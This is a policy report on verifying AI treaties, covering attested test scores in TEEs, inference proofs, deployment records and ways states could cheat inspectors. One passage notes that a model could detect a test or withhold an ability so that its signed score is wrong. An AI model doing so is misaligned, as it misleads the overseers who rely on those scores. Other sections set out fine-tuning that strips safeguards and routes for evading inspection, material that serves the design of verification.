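The chain begins with an optional preparation step for TEEs too small to hold the full model. The developer checks the TEE's attestation to confirm it is running the published program, then encrypts the model and sends it to the TEE. The program compresses the model into a more compact number format and hashes both versions. It signs a statement that the compressed version came from the original and returns an encrypted copy of the compressed model.

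For the audit, the developer sends the encrypted model to a fresh TEE. The auditor sends the encrypted questions, along with the program for running and scoring the test. The TEE runs the test in an isolated area so that malicious code hidden in the model or the test can't tamper with the result. It releases only one overall score and signs a statement linking that score to the hashes of the model and the test. The statement goes into a public log. Neither party sees the other's secrets, because the model and the questions are brought together only in the TEE, which neither party can see inside.

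When the model goes into use, another TEE downloads the statements from the log. It loads the developer's model only if the hash matches, and otherwise shuts down. A user sends an encrypted question and gets back the answer with a signed statement that links the model, question, answer and audit score. A user who receives a harmful answer can take that statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

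### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. They used Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, covering exam questions, news summaries and toxic messages. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model on ordinary processors without the TEE and the original 16-bit model on a GPU.

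| | TEE | Ordinary processors, no TEE | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Exam questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that using processors with a trusted execution environment (TEE) cost 21.7 times as much as using a GPU, but their own prices ($5.80 against $0.12) give a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches the cost of ordinary processors without the TEE.

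Speed is a bigger obstacle than price. At the prototype's 1.84 tokens a second, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours. A single agent task that used the full 50-million-token budget from AISI's cyber tests would take about ten months. The prototype is therefore practical only for tests with short questions and answers.

Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on GPUs with their own protected mode to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. The protection itself seems to add much less overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, gives an overhead of under 7 per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. At 7 per cent, the GPU price in the table would rise from 12 cents to about 13.

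Larger models are also becoming feasible. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes machines that encrypt the links between several GPUs and release the encryption keys only after the attestation checks succeed. The parts for a GPU version of the complete protocol therefore exist, although nobody appears to have published one. But chip makers have made a trade-off that suits a treaty poorly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* also notes that they have accepted weaker resistance to physical attack in exchange for very low overhead.

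Running every step on several kinds of TEE and letting each party choose which signature to believe would reduce the dependence on a single chip maker. Chinese inspectors could rely on a Chinese chip and American inspectors on an American one. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that the weights and the questions then go into every chip, so a single compromised chip can leak them.

Rival states could instead have inspectors run the secret test in the secure room used for recomputation, on weights that match *C*. When inspectors later re-ran a sample of recorded outputs there, they would use weights that match the same *C*, so each output that passed would be linked to the test score. But the room would need much more computing power than one used only for recomputation. One long agent task can use more than twice as many tokens as all 3,200 texts in Cankaya's example of recomputation, which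 come to about 19 million.

### When the audited model is a compressed copy

Because of the preparation step, the model tested can differ from the model in use, which is the problem the scheme is meant to solve. Schnabl and colleagues allow a developer to audit the compressed copy and then deploy the full model, treating the result as approximately valid for the full model. The signed statement proves that the copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike.

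In the prototype, the compressed copy answered 51.4 per cent of the exam questions correctly and the full model answered 58.9 per cent. If an agreement banned any model that scored above 55 per cent, the compressed copy would comply, and the developer could then deploy the full model.

Compression may account for only part of that difference. The two runs also allowed different lengths of text, and the compressed copy's score rises to 57.4 per cent if the marker counts only the answers it could read. Still, a verifier can't assume the difference will be small for every model and test. If the treaty limits what models can do, the error also favours the state, because the test measures the weaker copy.

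An agreement can tie a test result to the model in use by requiring the tested and deployed models to have the same hash. If only a compressed copy of the model fits on the protected hardware used for testing, the state can deploy that copy, or inspectors can test the full model on larger hardware.

### Proofs instead of trusted chips

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the chip's signature both for the test and for the model in use. In 2024, South and colleagues proposed this for test scores in *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zk-SNARKs*. A developer would prove that its committed weights achieve a stated score on public questions, without revealing the weights. Schnabl and colleagues describe the approach as orders of magnitude slower than their own.

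*zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. The developer publishes the model's design, a commitment to its weights, a set of test texts and a claimed result. It then proves that the committed weights achieve that result on those texts, and the auditor learns nothing more about the weights.

In both schemes the test is public, so a developer can train its model on the questions, which would make the score nearly worthless even if the proof is valid. Hiding the questions from the public wouldn't prevent this, because the prover still needs them to run the model and compute the proof. A TEE or a secure room can protect both the state's secrets and the inspectors', while a proof protects only the state's.

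Proofs are better suited to showing which model is in use, and they have recently become much faster. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves a reply came from a committed model while hiding the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) lists another proposal, closer to the opening example, that regulators use the proofs to make sure companies serve only approved models.

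Pogorelec reports that FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The commitment takes 39 minutes to compute and covers about 16 million requests. One H100 GPU can prove about 110 tokens a second, or 3,000 exchanges of 1,024 tokens in about eight hours, so a state could easily prove a random sample of its traffic.

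FlashProve can't handle more than 1,024 tokens per request, which rules out long agent tasks. By default, each proof checks only one token of the reply, though an optional setting checks all of them by a looser standard (Solberg, *Sable*, 2026). Anthropic's team used a proof assistant to verify the protocol, but Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match.

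Solberg's own system, Sable, proves whole replies in contexts of up to 16,384 tokens, including the random choice of each token. For a 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion weights, the proof costs about 6.4 cents. The proofs aren't zero-knowledge, however, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, so Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are public.

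FlashProve and Sable prove statements about a version of the model that calculates entirely in whole numbers, which differs slightly from the model that developers normally run. Solberg found that one such version gave the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. If inspectors test the original and the state proves that it is running the whole-number version, the score is for a slightly different model from the one in use, so here too inspectors have to test the version that the state will run.

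*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the whole-number version. It records the model's ordinary calculations and proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct to within rounding error. Under the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response and still pass. Lowering the tolerated share to 10 per cent would multiply the work of proving by about 6.6. The default may be enough to catch a company that saves money by using a cheaper model, but a state could use the allowance to have a forbidden model write the important parts of each answer.

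A treaty can use different methods for the test and for everyday traffic. The test happens rarely, so the parties can use a slow and thorough procedure for it. The much faster spot checks that Anchuri and colleagues developed might be enough for everyday traffic.

### The deployment record

So far the chain has tied a score to a set of weights. But the same weights can behave very differently with other instructions, tools or filters, or with more computing power. The score is informative about the model in use only if these are also the same as in the test. The parties therefore need to commit to a deployment record that lists everything that shapes the model's outputs.

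| Item in the record | What a change can do | What the state commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fine-tuning or an adapter can remove trained refusals | Every file of weights that the program loads |
| Number format | Compression can alter what the model gets right | The weights as the chips use them |
| Instructions | A system prompt can tell the model to stop being cautious | The full text |
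| Tools | Internet access lets a model carry out an attack it could otherwise only describe | Each tool's code and permissions |
| Filters | Without them, users get answers to requests that the system would have blocked | The filter's rules, and its own weights if it is a model |
| Computing budget | More tokens let the model finish longer tasks | The limit and the program that enforces it |

The state hashes each item and combines the hashes *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>6</sub> with a long random number *r*:

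*D* = *H*(*r*, *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>, …, *h*<sub>6</sub>).

*D* then replaces *C* in the four steps. Everything except the weights is small, so a trusted machine can check it quickly. If the state arranges the items in a Merkle tree, inspectors can also see which one has changed without reading any of them. This would be useful for a military system, whose instructions may be as secret as its weights.

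Parts of such a record already exist. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* reports that Microsoft's confidential AI service publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. Song proposes a single commitment to the weights, number formats, hidden instructions and the rule for choosing tokens. Filters that run as separate models are outside that commitment, so each would need its own commitment.

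Some items are hard to fix in advance. The state can commit to the code of a web-search tool but not to the pages the tool will find next month. A limit on tokens per request doesn't limit a whole project, because a program can feed each answer into the next request. The state's analysts will also write new instructions every day.

The test has to vary whatever the record leaves open. If analysts can write any instructions they like, inspectors have to search for those that bring out the most dangerous behaviour. If nobody can enforce a computing budget, inspectors should test with the largest one the state could plausibly use, because the budget can greatly affect the results, as it did in AISI's cyber tests.

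A detailed record makes the test easier because inspectors have fewer possibilities to cover. But the record also changes more often, and each change may mean the old result no longer applies.

### When does a change call for a new test?

Under the simplest rule, the state needs a new test whenever *D* changes, so the two sides never have to agree on whether a change is important. At the GPU price in the prototype, a test of 3,000 questions at 1,000 tokens each would cost about $4, and a test of 100 agent tasks at 50 million tokens each would cost about $6,000. Testing a frontier model would cost considerably more, but a government could still pay for such tests every week.

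Expert time is scarcer. A skilled team that needs four weeks to search for a model's hidden abilities can't repeat the search every week. A strict rule might also lead a state to put off fixing a security flaw, because the fix would leave it without an approved model until the team finished its search.

The agreement could instead list changes that don't need a new test. Each entry should describe a process that a machine can carry out and certify, such as converting the weights from one number format to another with a named program. In the preparation step of Attestable Audits, a TEE runs such a program and signs a statement that the model with the new hash was made from the model with the old one. A quick test of the result is still sensible, because compression can shift scores.

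Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the same step could handle fine-tuning. It could certify what data the state used, but even a small amount of fine-tuning shouldn't be on a list of harmless changes. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for under 20 cents, could remove the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened them, though by less.

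*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing AI systems in use and concluded that fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model, although controls in the surrounding platform can survive. None of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Such a state also controls the platform, so the deployment record has to include the filters. A cap on the number of training examples, or on how far the weights move, would not protect an agreement if ten examples can be enough to remove the safeguards.

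Under a third rule, inspectors test behaviour directly by putting a fixed set of questions to each new version. They require the full test only if the results have changed by more than an agreed amount. Suppose a model gives dangerous help on 0.1 per cent of pathogen questions, and an update raises this to 1 per cent. On 1,000 independent questions, the old version would give dangerous help about once and the new one about ten times. If four or more dangerous answers trigger the full test, inspectors will catch the change about 99 per cent of the time. An update that leaves the rate at 0.1 per cent will trigger the full test about 2 per cent of the time.

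Inspectors have to compare each new version with the last one that went through the full test. If they compared each version only with the one before, a state could stay within a limit of one percentage point every week and still move 20 points in 20 weeks. The questions also reveal changes only in the behaviour they cover. An update that made the model better at attacking networks might not change any of its answers about pathogens.

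These rules work better in combination. Any new record could go through the automated test, which takes few resources and needs no judgement. A certified change of number format would need no further review if the scores held steady. Further training, a new tool, a weaker filter or a larger computing budget would require the expert team to return. The parties could let a state install an urgent security fix before the test, but they would have to accept an untested version running for a few days.

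### What a signed score leaves open

Tying a test result to the model in use shows that the result applies to that model, but it doesn't make the result more valid. If the model detected the test or withheld an ability, the score was wrong from the start. Every answer would then carry a signed link to a wrong score, and the signature may make that score look more reliable than it is.

A result can also become outdated while the record stays the same. Someone may find a new jailbreak or a better way to bring out the model's abilities, and the old score will then understate the danger. Signed results therefore need an expiry date.

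Registration makes it easier to correct a mistaken approval. Baker and colleagues describe much of verification as identifying which models, data and code a party used, so that inspectors can run the tests they want on them. Inspectors who approved a model in March could apply a better test to the registered version in September and learn that it is dangerous, but by then the state would have been using it for six months.

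## Where could a party cheat between the two checks?

A state could meet every requirement of the agreement and then try to use a forbidden model without being caught. It would have declared a data centre, registered a model and passed the test, and devices on the data centre's cables would be hashing its traffic for the inspectors. The treaty's drafters have to work out how the state could still cheat, what would expose each method, and what both sides would have to accept to make that detection possible.

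### Another model answers some requests

The state could use the registered model for nearly all requests and send one in 10,000, all from its weapons laboratories, to a forbidden model. The test result would still be accurate for the registered model, and the registered file would still match its hash. Inspectors who query the public service would always reach the registered model, because they can't pose as a weapons laboratory.

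Re-running recorded outputs would expose this, since the records include everyone's requests. If one output in 10,000 is false, inspectors need to check about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Based on Cankaya's estimates, about 30 server processors could do this in a day, or about 300 if they have to imitate the original chips. Providing the processors is easier than getting the state to accept the taps, the stored traffic and the secure room, which the checks also require.

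Inspectors could use far fewer checks if the treaty let them sample some customers more heavily. If the laboratories send 0.1 per cent of all requests, and a tenth of those go to the forbidden model, inspectors who sample only the laboratories' requests need about 30 checks instead of 30,000. But the state would have to label its traffic by customer, which would reveal how much its laboratories use AI. It could also mislabel the requests it wants to hide, so inspectors would still need a random sample of all requests.

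### The state replaces the model after the inspection

The state could also wait for the inspectors to leave and then load a different model. At ten gigabytes a second, a terabyte of weights loads in under two minutes, so an hour's notice of the next visit is enough time to switch back. Visits are also rare. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites as a precedent the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia conducted at each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022. Eighteen one-day visits cover 5 per cent of the year.

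Inspectors who relied on occasional visits alone would therefore miss the swap, but continuous records make it easy to catch, because inspectors can choose outputs from any day since their last visit. If they re-run 100 outputs from each day, and the forbidden model handled all the traffic for three days, about 300 checks will fail.

The state has to keep its records for the whole period between visits. A billion outputs of 1,000 tokens each come to about 4 terabytes of text. Storing that much every day for 90 days would cost about $16,000 at $45 a terabyte, the price Baker and colleagues used for solid-state drives. Secrecy is a bigger problem than storage, since the records might include medical conversations or classified intelligence that the state would rather delete.

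A bolder state might install the replacement openly and call it a routine update. Volkswagen did much the same with its diesel cars.

### How Volkswagen passed its tests

American regulators test a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised this sequence and turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving the software cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model year 2009 onwards. In 2014 the engineers updated the software to also recognise a test from the angle of the steering wheel. They installed the update in cars already on the road and told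 regulators that it would improve durability.

The researchers who exposed the scheme weren't looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean, as Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*, recall. It paid West Virginia University about $69,000 to measure three cars on Californian roads with portable equipment. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these results for nitrogen oxides:

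| Car | Laboratory test (limit 0.044 g/km) | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on a hilly route |

An identity check would not have helped, because the car on the rollers and the car on the road were running the same software. The researchers found the difference by measuring the cars in ordinary use. The EPA began screening for such software in September 2015, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, and the settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the same type of equipment the researchers had used. Carder and colleagues also suggested testing with surprise driving sequences, or ones that regulators change from time to time.

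The nearest equivalent for an AI model is a test built from real requests. This is harder to arrange than a car test, which anyone can do by hiring a car and putting a sensor on its exhaust pipe. Outsiders can't hire a government's military model, and the government would have to let trusted machines read its users' requests.

### A second model on undeclared chips

In the cases so far, the forbidden model runs in a building that inspectors know about. The state could instead run only the registered model there and the forbidden one at an undeclared site.

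Every identity method starts from something the prover presents, whether a file to hash, a chip that sends a signed report, a recorded output to reproduce, or a service to query. Inspectors get none of these from an undeclared site. The results at the declared site would be the same whether or not a hidden one existed, so inspectors who thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a hidden site should still think so after any number of clean checks.

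How big a hidden site has to be depends on what the treaty forbids. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or limiting AI. Four of them set thresholds, which would limit the total computing used to train a model to between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations. The table shows how long hidden H100s would take to reach each limit if each chip did 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak.

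| Limit on training | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> operations | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container and could hold seven copies of a model with a terabyte of weights. If the model uses 100 billion weights for each token and the chips run at a tenth of their peak speed, the container produces about 4 billion tokens a day, enough for more than 80 tasks a day at the 50-million-token budget that AISI used in its cyber tests. A state that trained a forbidden model before the agreement, or stole one, could therefore use it for weapons research at a very small site.

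### What could reveal a hidden site?

Analysts looking at satellite images recognise a data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how this clue becomes less useful as the site gets smaller.

| Size | Power | Visible cooling | Data centres worldwide that use at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers, odd on so small a building | About 335 to 1,325 |
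| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

One program for finding data centres in satellite images recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. This is a single study from public data, and intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody had tried to hide the sites in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult. Even a perfect analysis of a site may not show outsiders who is using it, according to the research group Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

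**Power data.** AI chips draw power steadily day and night, while most businesses use much less at night. Inspectors with a utility's records could look for flat demand, but cryptocurrency mines and cold stores show it too. A 0.1 MW site is also hidden among millions of ordinary commercial customers. A state can also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW and notes that some aircraft carriers' reactors produce electricity on that scale. Performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so in three years a site with the same power supply could do about four times as much computing.

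Tracking chips is the most promising way to stop a hidden site from growing. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and three firms make the fast memory they need, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a declared building. Chips that states already own are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular company. They expect that further work could identify the owners of most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the most powerful known data centre has the computing power of 1.1 million H100s. If new chips were tracked, the hidden stock would stop growing and slowly become obsolete, but a state could use it in the meantime.

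**Underground and underwater sites.** Surveys that detect tunnelling may not distinguish a data centre from other underground construction. Heat from an underwater data centre is hard to detect, but repairs there are very difficult. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, cite Meta's training of Llama 3, which stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Building the site would also be conspicuous, because only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues consider an underwater site less likely than one underground or disguised as a factory.

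A hidden site needs researchers, builders, guards, chip suppliers and accountants, any of whom might report it. If 500 people know about the site and each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 92 per cent. With 50 people, it is 22 per cent. The true figures could be much lower, because a state will choose loyal staff and watch them. Baker and colleagues suggest that every employee visit the verifier privately for the same length of time, so that the state can't tell who reported something. Paying informants may also help. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, cite an American programme that pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties and once awarded $83 million in a single case. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes sting operations,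 in which agents pretend to recruit for a secret project to see who accepts.

A state could also split a training run among many small sites. Ansari compares this to dividing a bank deposit to stay below a reporting limit, and cites a calculation that 58 runs of 10<sup>22</sup> operations could disguise the training of the language model BLOOM. Ansari warns that large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if methods for splitting them keep improving. Harack and colleagues allow for this by assuming that splitting a run has almost no disadvantage, so verification has to cover small data centres too.

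Others are more confident that hidden training would be detected. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that several detection methods together make it highly unlikely that such an operation would stay secret, though MIRI is promoting its own agreement, which depends on this. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* accepts that no single intelligence method would defeat a determined state, but argues that financial and procurement records would be especially useful. That seems right, since splitting a run makes each building less conspicuous but requires more sites, more purchases and usually more people. There is less reason for confidence about detecting a single container running a finished model, which needs only one site, few purchases and few people.

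A serious search would be very intrusive. Inspectors would need access to chip factories and to customs and utility records, as well as the right to demand entry to a suspicious building that might turn out to be a secret military site with no AI in it.

### Using a permitted model to train a forbidden one

The state could use the registered model's answers to train another model that it never registers. Recomputation would confirm the answers because the registered model did produce them, and that model's test score would still be accurate.

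This might take very little data and computing. A million examples of 2,000 tokens each come to 2 billion tokens, or 0.2 per cent of one day's output from a data centre that produces a trillion tokens a day. Training an existing model with 100 billion weights on them takes about six operations per weight per token, or 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> in total. A hundred H100s could do that in about eight hours. The total is also only about an eighth of 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the lowest threshold for monitoring training in any of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed. Two billion tokens may not be enough to pass on a particular dangerous ability, but a rule based on computing alone would not reveal the attempt.

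Inspectors would have a better chance if software in the secure room searched the recorded traffic for signs that the model was producing training examples in bulk. The software would have to read what users asked, which is more intrusive than comparing numbers. Ordinary companies also produce training data for innocent reasons. A watermark in the registered model's answers would help only after inspectors had found the new model. The treaty can at least close the legal gap by requiring parties to register any model trained on more than an agreed quantity of a registered model's outputs. Harack and colleagues still list "data-centric distillation" among the open-ended challenges in evaluating models.

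### Blaming a fault

When regulators asked Volkswagen why its cars polluted more on the road than in tests, its employees gave them test results and presentations that pointed to innocent mechanical problems. They did this for over 18 months, while the regulators' questions became more specific. A state whose outputs fail a re-run could do the same, and its story would be believable because accidental faults can also make a re-run fail.

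Suppose inspectors make 3 million checks, enough to detect a forbidden model behind one output in a million. If one honest output in 10,000 fails the comparison, they will get about 300 false alarms and three real ones. Only about 1 per cent of the alarms will be real, so the state can truthfully say that nearly all of them are faults.

Repeating each check on a different machine removes false alarms caused by errors in the inspectors' computers. If those errors cause nine in ten false alarms, 30 false alarms will remain alongside the three real ones. The remaining false alarms come from errors in the state's records, perhaps because its software logged the wrong batch size, and they will recur however often the inspectors repeat the check.

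Random hardware errors are a weak explanation for a large number of mismatches. Baker and colleagues cite two studies that found at most 1 and 30 memory errors, respectively, per billion hours of a device's operation. At the higher rate, 100,000 devices would have about 26 errors a year. Inspectors sampling from a billion outputs a day would almost never see an output affected by one, unless the error damaged the stored weights and spoiled many outputs. But other faults are more common. Teague and colleagues quote a list of frequent problems in GPU clusters that includes silent data corruption. The two sides would benefit from measuring the normal error rate in a trial period, before anyone has a reason to exaggerate it.

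The pattern of alarms can also help separate faults from cheating. Suppose inspectors have 40 unexplained alarms, and eight of them come from military customers who send 2 per cent of the traffic. If the faults had nothing to do with the customer, the chance of eight or more coming from this group would be about one in a million. The cause could still be innocent, such as a faulty server that only the military uses, but the inspectors would know to look at the military traffic.

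None of this works unless the agreement sets out in advance how an anomaly becomes a finding. Baker and colleagues list responses of increasing severity, which a treaty could arrange like this, with a deadline for each:

1. Inspectors repeat the check on independent computers and close the case if the results now match.
2. The state explains the mismatch and supplies its logs.
3. Inspectors take more samples from the same machine, period or customer, and examine the hardware.
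4. They apply more intrusive measures, but only to the part of the data centre in question.
5. The state pauses the affected chips until the question is settled.
6. An agreed body makes a finding, and the other parties may impose partial penalties if doubt remains.

False alarms become expensive towards the end of this list. Pausing 10,000 H100s costs $480,000 a day at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The early steps should therefore be quick and routine. Refusing to cooperate can itself count as a violation, so that inspectors don't have to prove what the state was hiding.

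Inspectors may also have to decide whether a company acted alone or with its government's help. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory. A government is better placed than foreign inspectors to notice these violations, so if it fails to report one, the other parties have some reason to think it was complicit.

### When does the risk of exposure deter a state?

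A state that would gain *G* from cheating and lose *L* if caught is deterred once the probability of being caught reaches *G*/(*G* + *L*). In practice, it loses *L* only if inspectors notice the violation, they convince the other parties that it was deliberate, and those parties impose the penalty. If the chances of these steps are 60, 50 and 50 per cent, the chance of punishment is only 15 per cent. That is enough to deter the state if the loss is nine times the gain (a threshold of 10 per cent), but not if it is three times the gain (25 per cent). If agreed procedures ensured that inspectors could always prove that a violation they noticed was deliberate, the chance of punishment would double to 30 per cent without better detection equipment.

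The Volkswagen case shows that a heavy penalty doesn't deter anyone who fails to expect it. The Los Angeles Times (2017) put the total cost of the scandal at about $21 billion, but earlier penalties had given the company little reason to expect a cost that large. Carder and colleagues note that in 1974 Volkswagen settled a case over similar devices for $120,000. A treaty that leaves penalties to be negotiated after a violation makes the same miscalculation more likely.

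Deterrence also fails if successful cheating would put the state beyond punishment. If a forbidden model gave it a decisive military advantage, exposure a year later would do it little harm, so the cheating would have to be detected before the state gained that advantage. A state that believes its rival is already cheating may also see complying as more dangerous than cheating. Clean inspections at the rival's declared sites won't reassure it, because they don't cover hidden ones.

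Rules are usually easier to enforce when breaking them takes a long time, because inspectors have longer to discover the violation. If they have a 5 per cent chance each month of discovering a hidden site, they have a 46 per cent chance of discovering it within a year. Training a model with 10<sup>27</sup> operations on 10,000 hidden H100s would take nearly eight years, and at the same monthly rate the state would almost certainly be caught before it finished. A state that already has a forbidden model and needs only a thousand answers from it could get them in a day, so inspectors would have little chance of catching it.

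## Which treaty claims can each method support?

Drafters can choose promises that inspectors can check, though they can't stop a state from looking for ways to cheat. Three recent texts show which promises are under discussion. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI that far surpasses humans, mainly by limiting the computing used in training and by tracking chips.

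Amodo, the hardware firm building a recomputation pilot, suggests narrower claims, such as that certain chips do only inference, or that the model running on them has passed agreed tests. On 24 November 2026, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published a paper on turning broad goals into checkable claims. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) treat what they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches as complementary.

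Most known methods fit roughly under one of those headings. Audits and interviews are forms of oversight, zero-knowledge proofs and signed test scores are forms of proof, and network taps and secure rooms are infrastructure. Supporting a treaty claim usually takes more than one of these kinds of method. For example, a proof that the registered model wrote a given answer doesn't cover answers that no device recorded.

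The table gives the best method for each of seven claims. "Pilot" means engineers are building or testing parts of the system, and "on paper" means only designs exist.

| Claim | Best method | What it leaves unproved | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| These chips do inference and no training | Slow links between groups of servers, network taps and recomputation | Small training runs within a group, and training elsewhere on the outputs | Pilot |
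| Only registered models are served here | Recomputation between rivals, attestation between allies | Very rare use of another model, and anything at an undeclared site | Pilot between rivals, close to usable between allies |
| This model passed test T | A test on protected hardware that signs the score and the model's hash | Whether T measures the danger, and whether the model behaved normally | Pilot |
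| This model lacks dangerous ability X | A search by experts who can fine-tune the model | Whether a better search would find X | Searches are usable now, but can't prove the claim |
| No party runs a model above a capability limit | A limit on training computation, chip tracking and searches for hidden sites | Abilities that come from better algorithms, heavier use or older models | On paper |
| A released model does not descend from a restricted one | Training records and a comparison of weights | Copying through the restricted model's answers | Comparisons work in research, records are on paper |
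| AI does not decide on nuclear use | Declared procedures and talks between officers | Whether a person really makes the decision | A political pledge |

### Inference without training

A ban on large new training runs would still let states use the models they have, so inspectors would need to tell training from inference. Scher and colleagues suggest restricting the connections between chips, because training needs much more communication between them than inference does.

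Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion weights on several groups of servers. After each step, the groups exchange an update for every weight, or about 200 gigabytes. Over a link that carries one gigabit a second, each exchange takes about 27 minutes, so a run of 100,000 steps would take five years. A group of servers generating 10,000 tokens a second for users sends only about 40 kilobytes of text a second, so the same link would hardly slow it.

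Developers can get around this by exchanging updates less often. If the groups exchanged updates only every 500 steps, the exchanges would take less than four days in total. The MIRI draft therefore bans research on methods for training across scattered sites. Slow links between groups also don't prevent training within a group, which may be enough to fine-tune a model and remove its safeguards.

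Inference can be part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the developer trains the model to write more like the best ones. A state could generate the answers in a declared data centre and do the rest elsewhere, so that the declared chips did only inference. Inspectors can therefore support only a narrower claim, that nobody carried out a large training run on these chips.

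If inspectors can't verify even that, the draft requires the operator to switch the chips off while inspectors confirm that they stay off. Inspectors could confirm this today, but the state would be unable to use the hardware.

### Only registered models

One of Cankaya's example rules would require states to have each AI system added to an approved list before using it, even internally. Recomputation is the best way for rival states to check such a rule, but it can support a claim of compliance only for a particular data centre. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared computing from the scope of their traffic-hashing system, so a treaty that allows only registered models in a country needs a separate search for hidden sites.

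Attestation may be enough for an ally or a domestic regulator. Ansari rates it as a near-term option and thinks companies could comply with a legal requirement within two or three years, because the underlying hardware is already in commercial use. Attestation still has to be integrated into the services that people use. Google and Amazon rent out protected machines, but neither offers this protection through its main interface for running AI models, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such service.

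### Passing a test and lacking an ability

The confidential part of verifying that a model passed a test has already been demonstrated on a small scale. OpenMined, a non-profit, worked with AISI and Anthropic to run code on private data from more than one of them, after all sides had inspected the code. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, believes this approach could work at scale today for commercial models. Harack is much less confident that it could protect state secrets from a great power, and for those suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee, which nobody has built.

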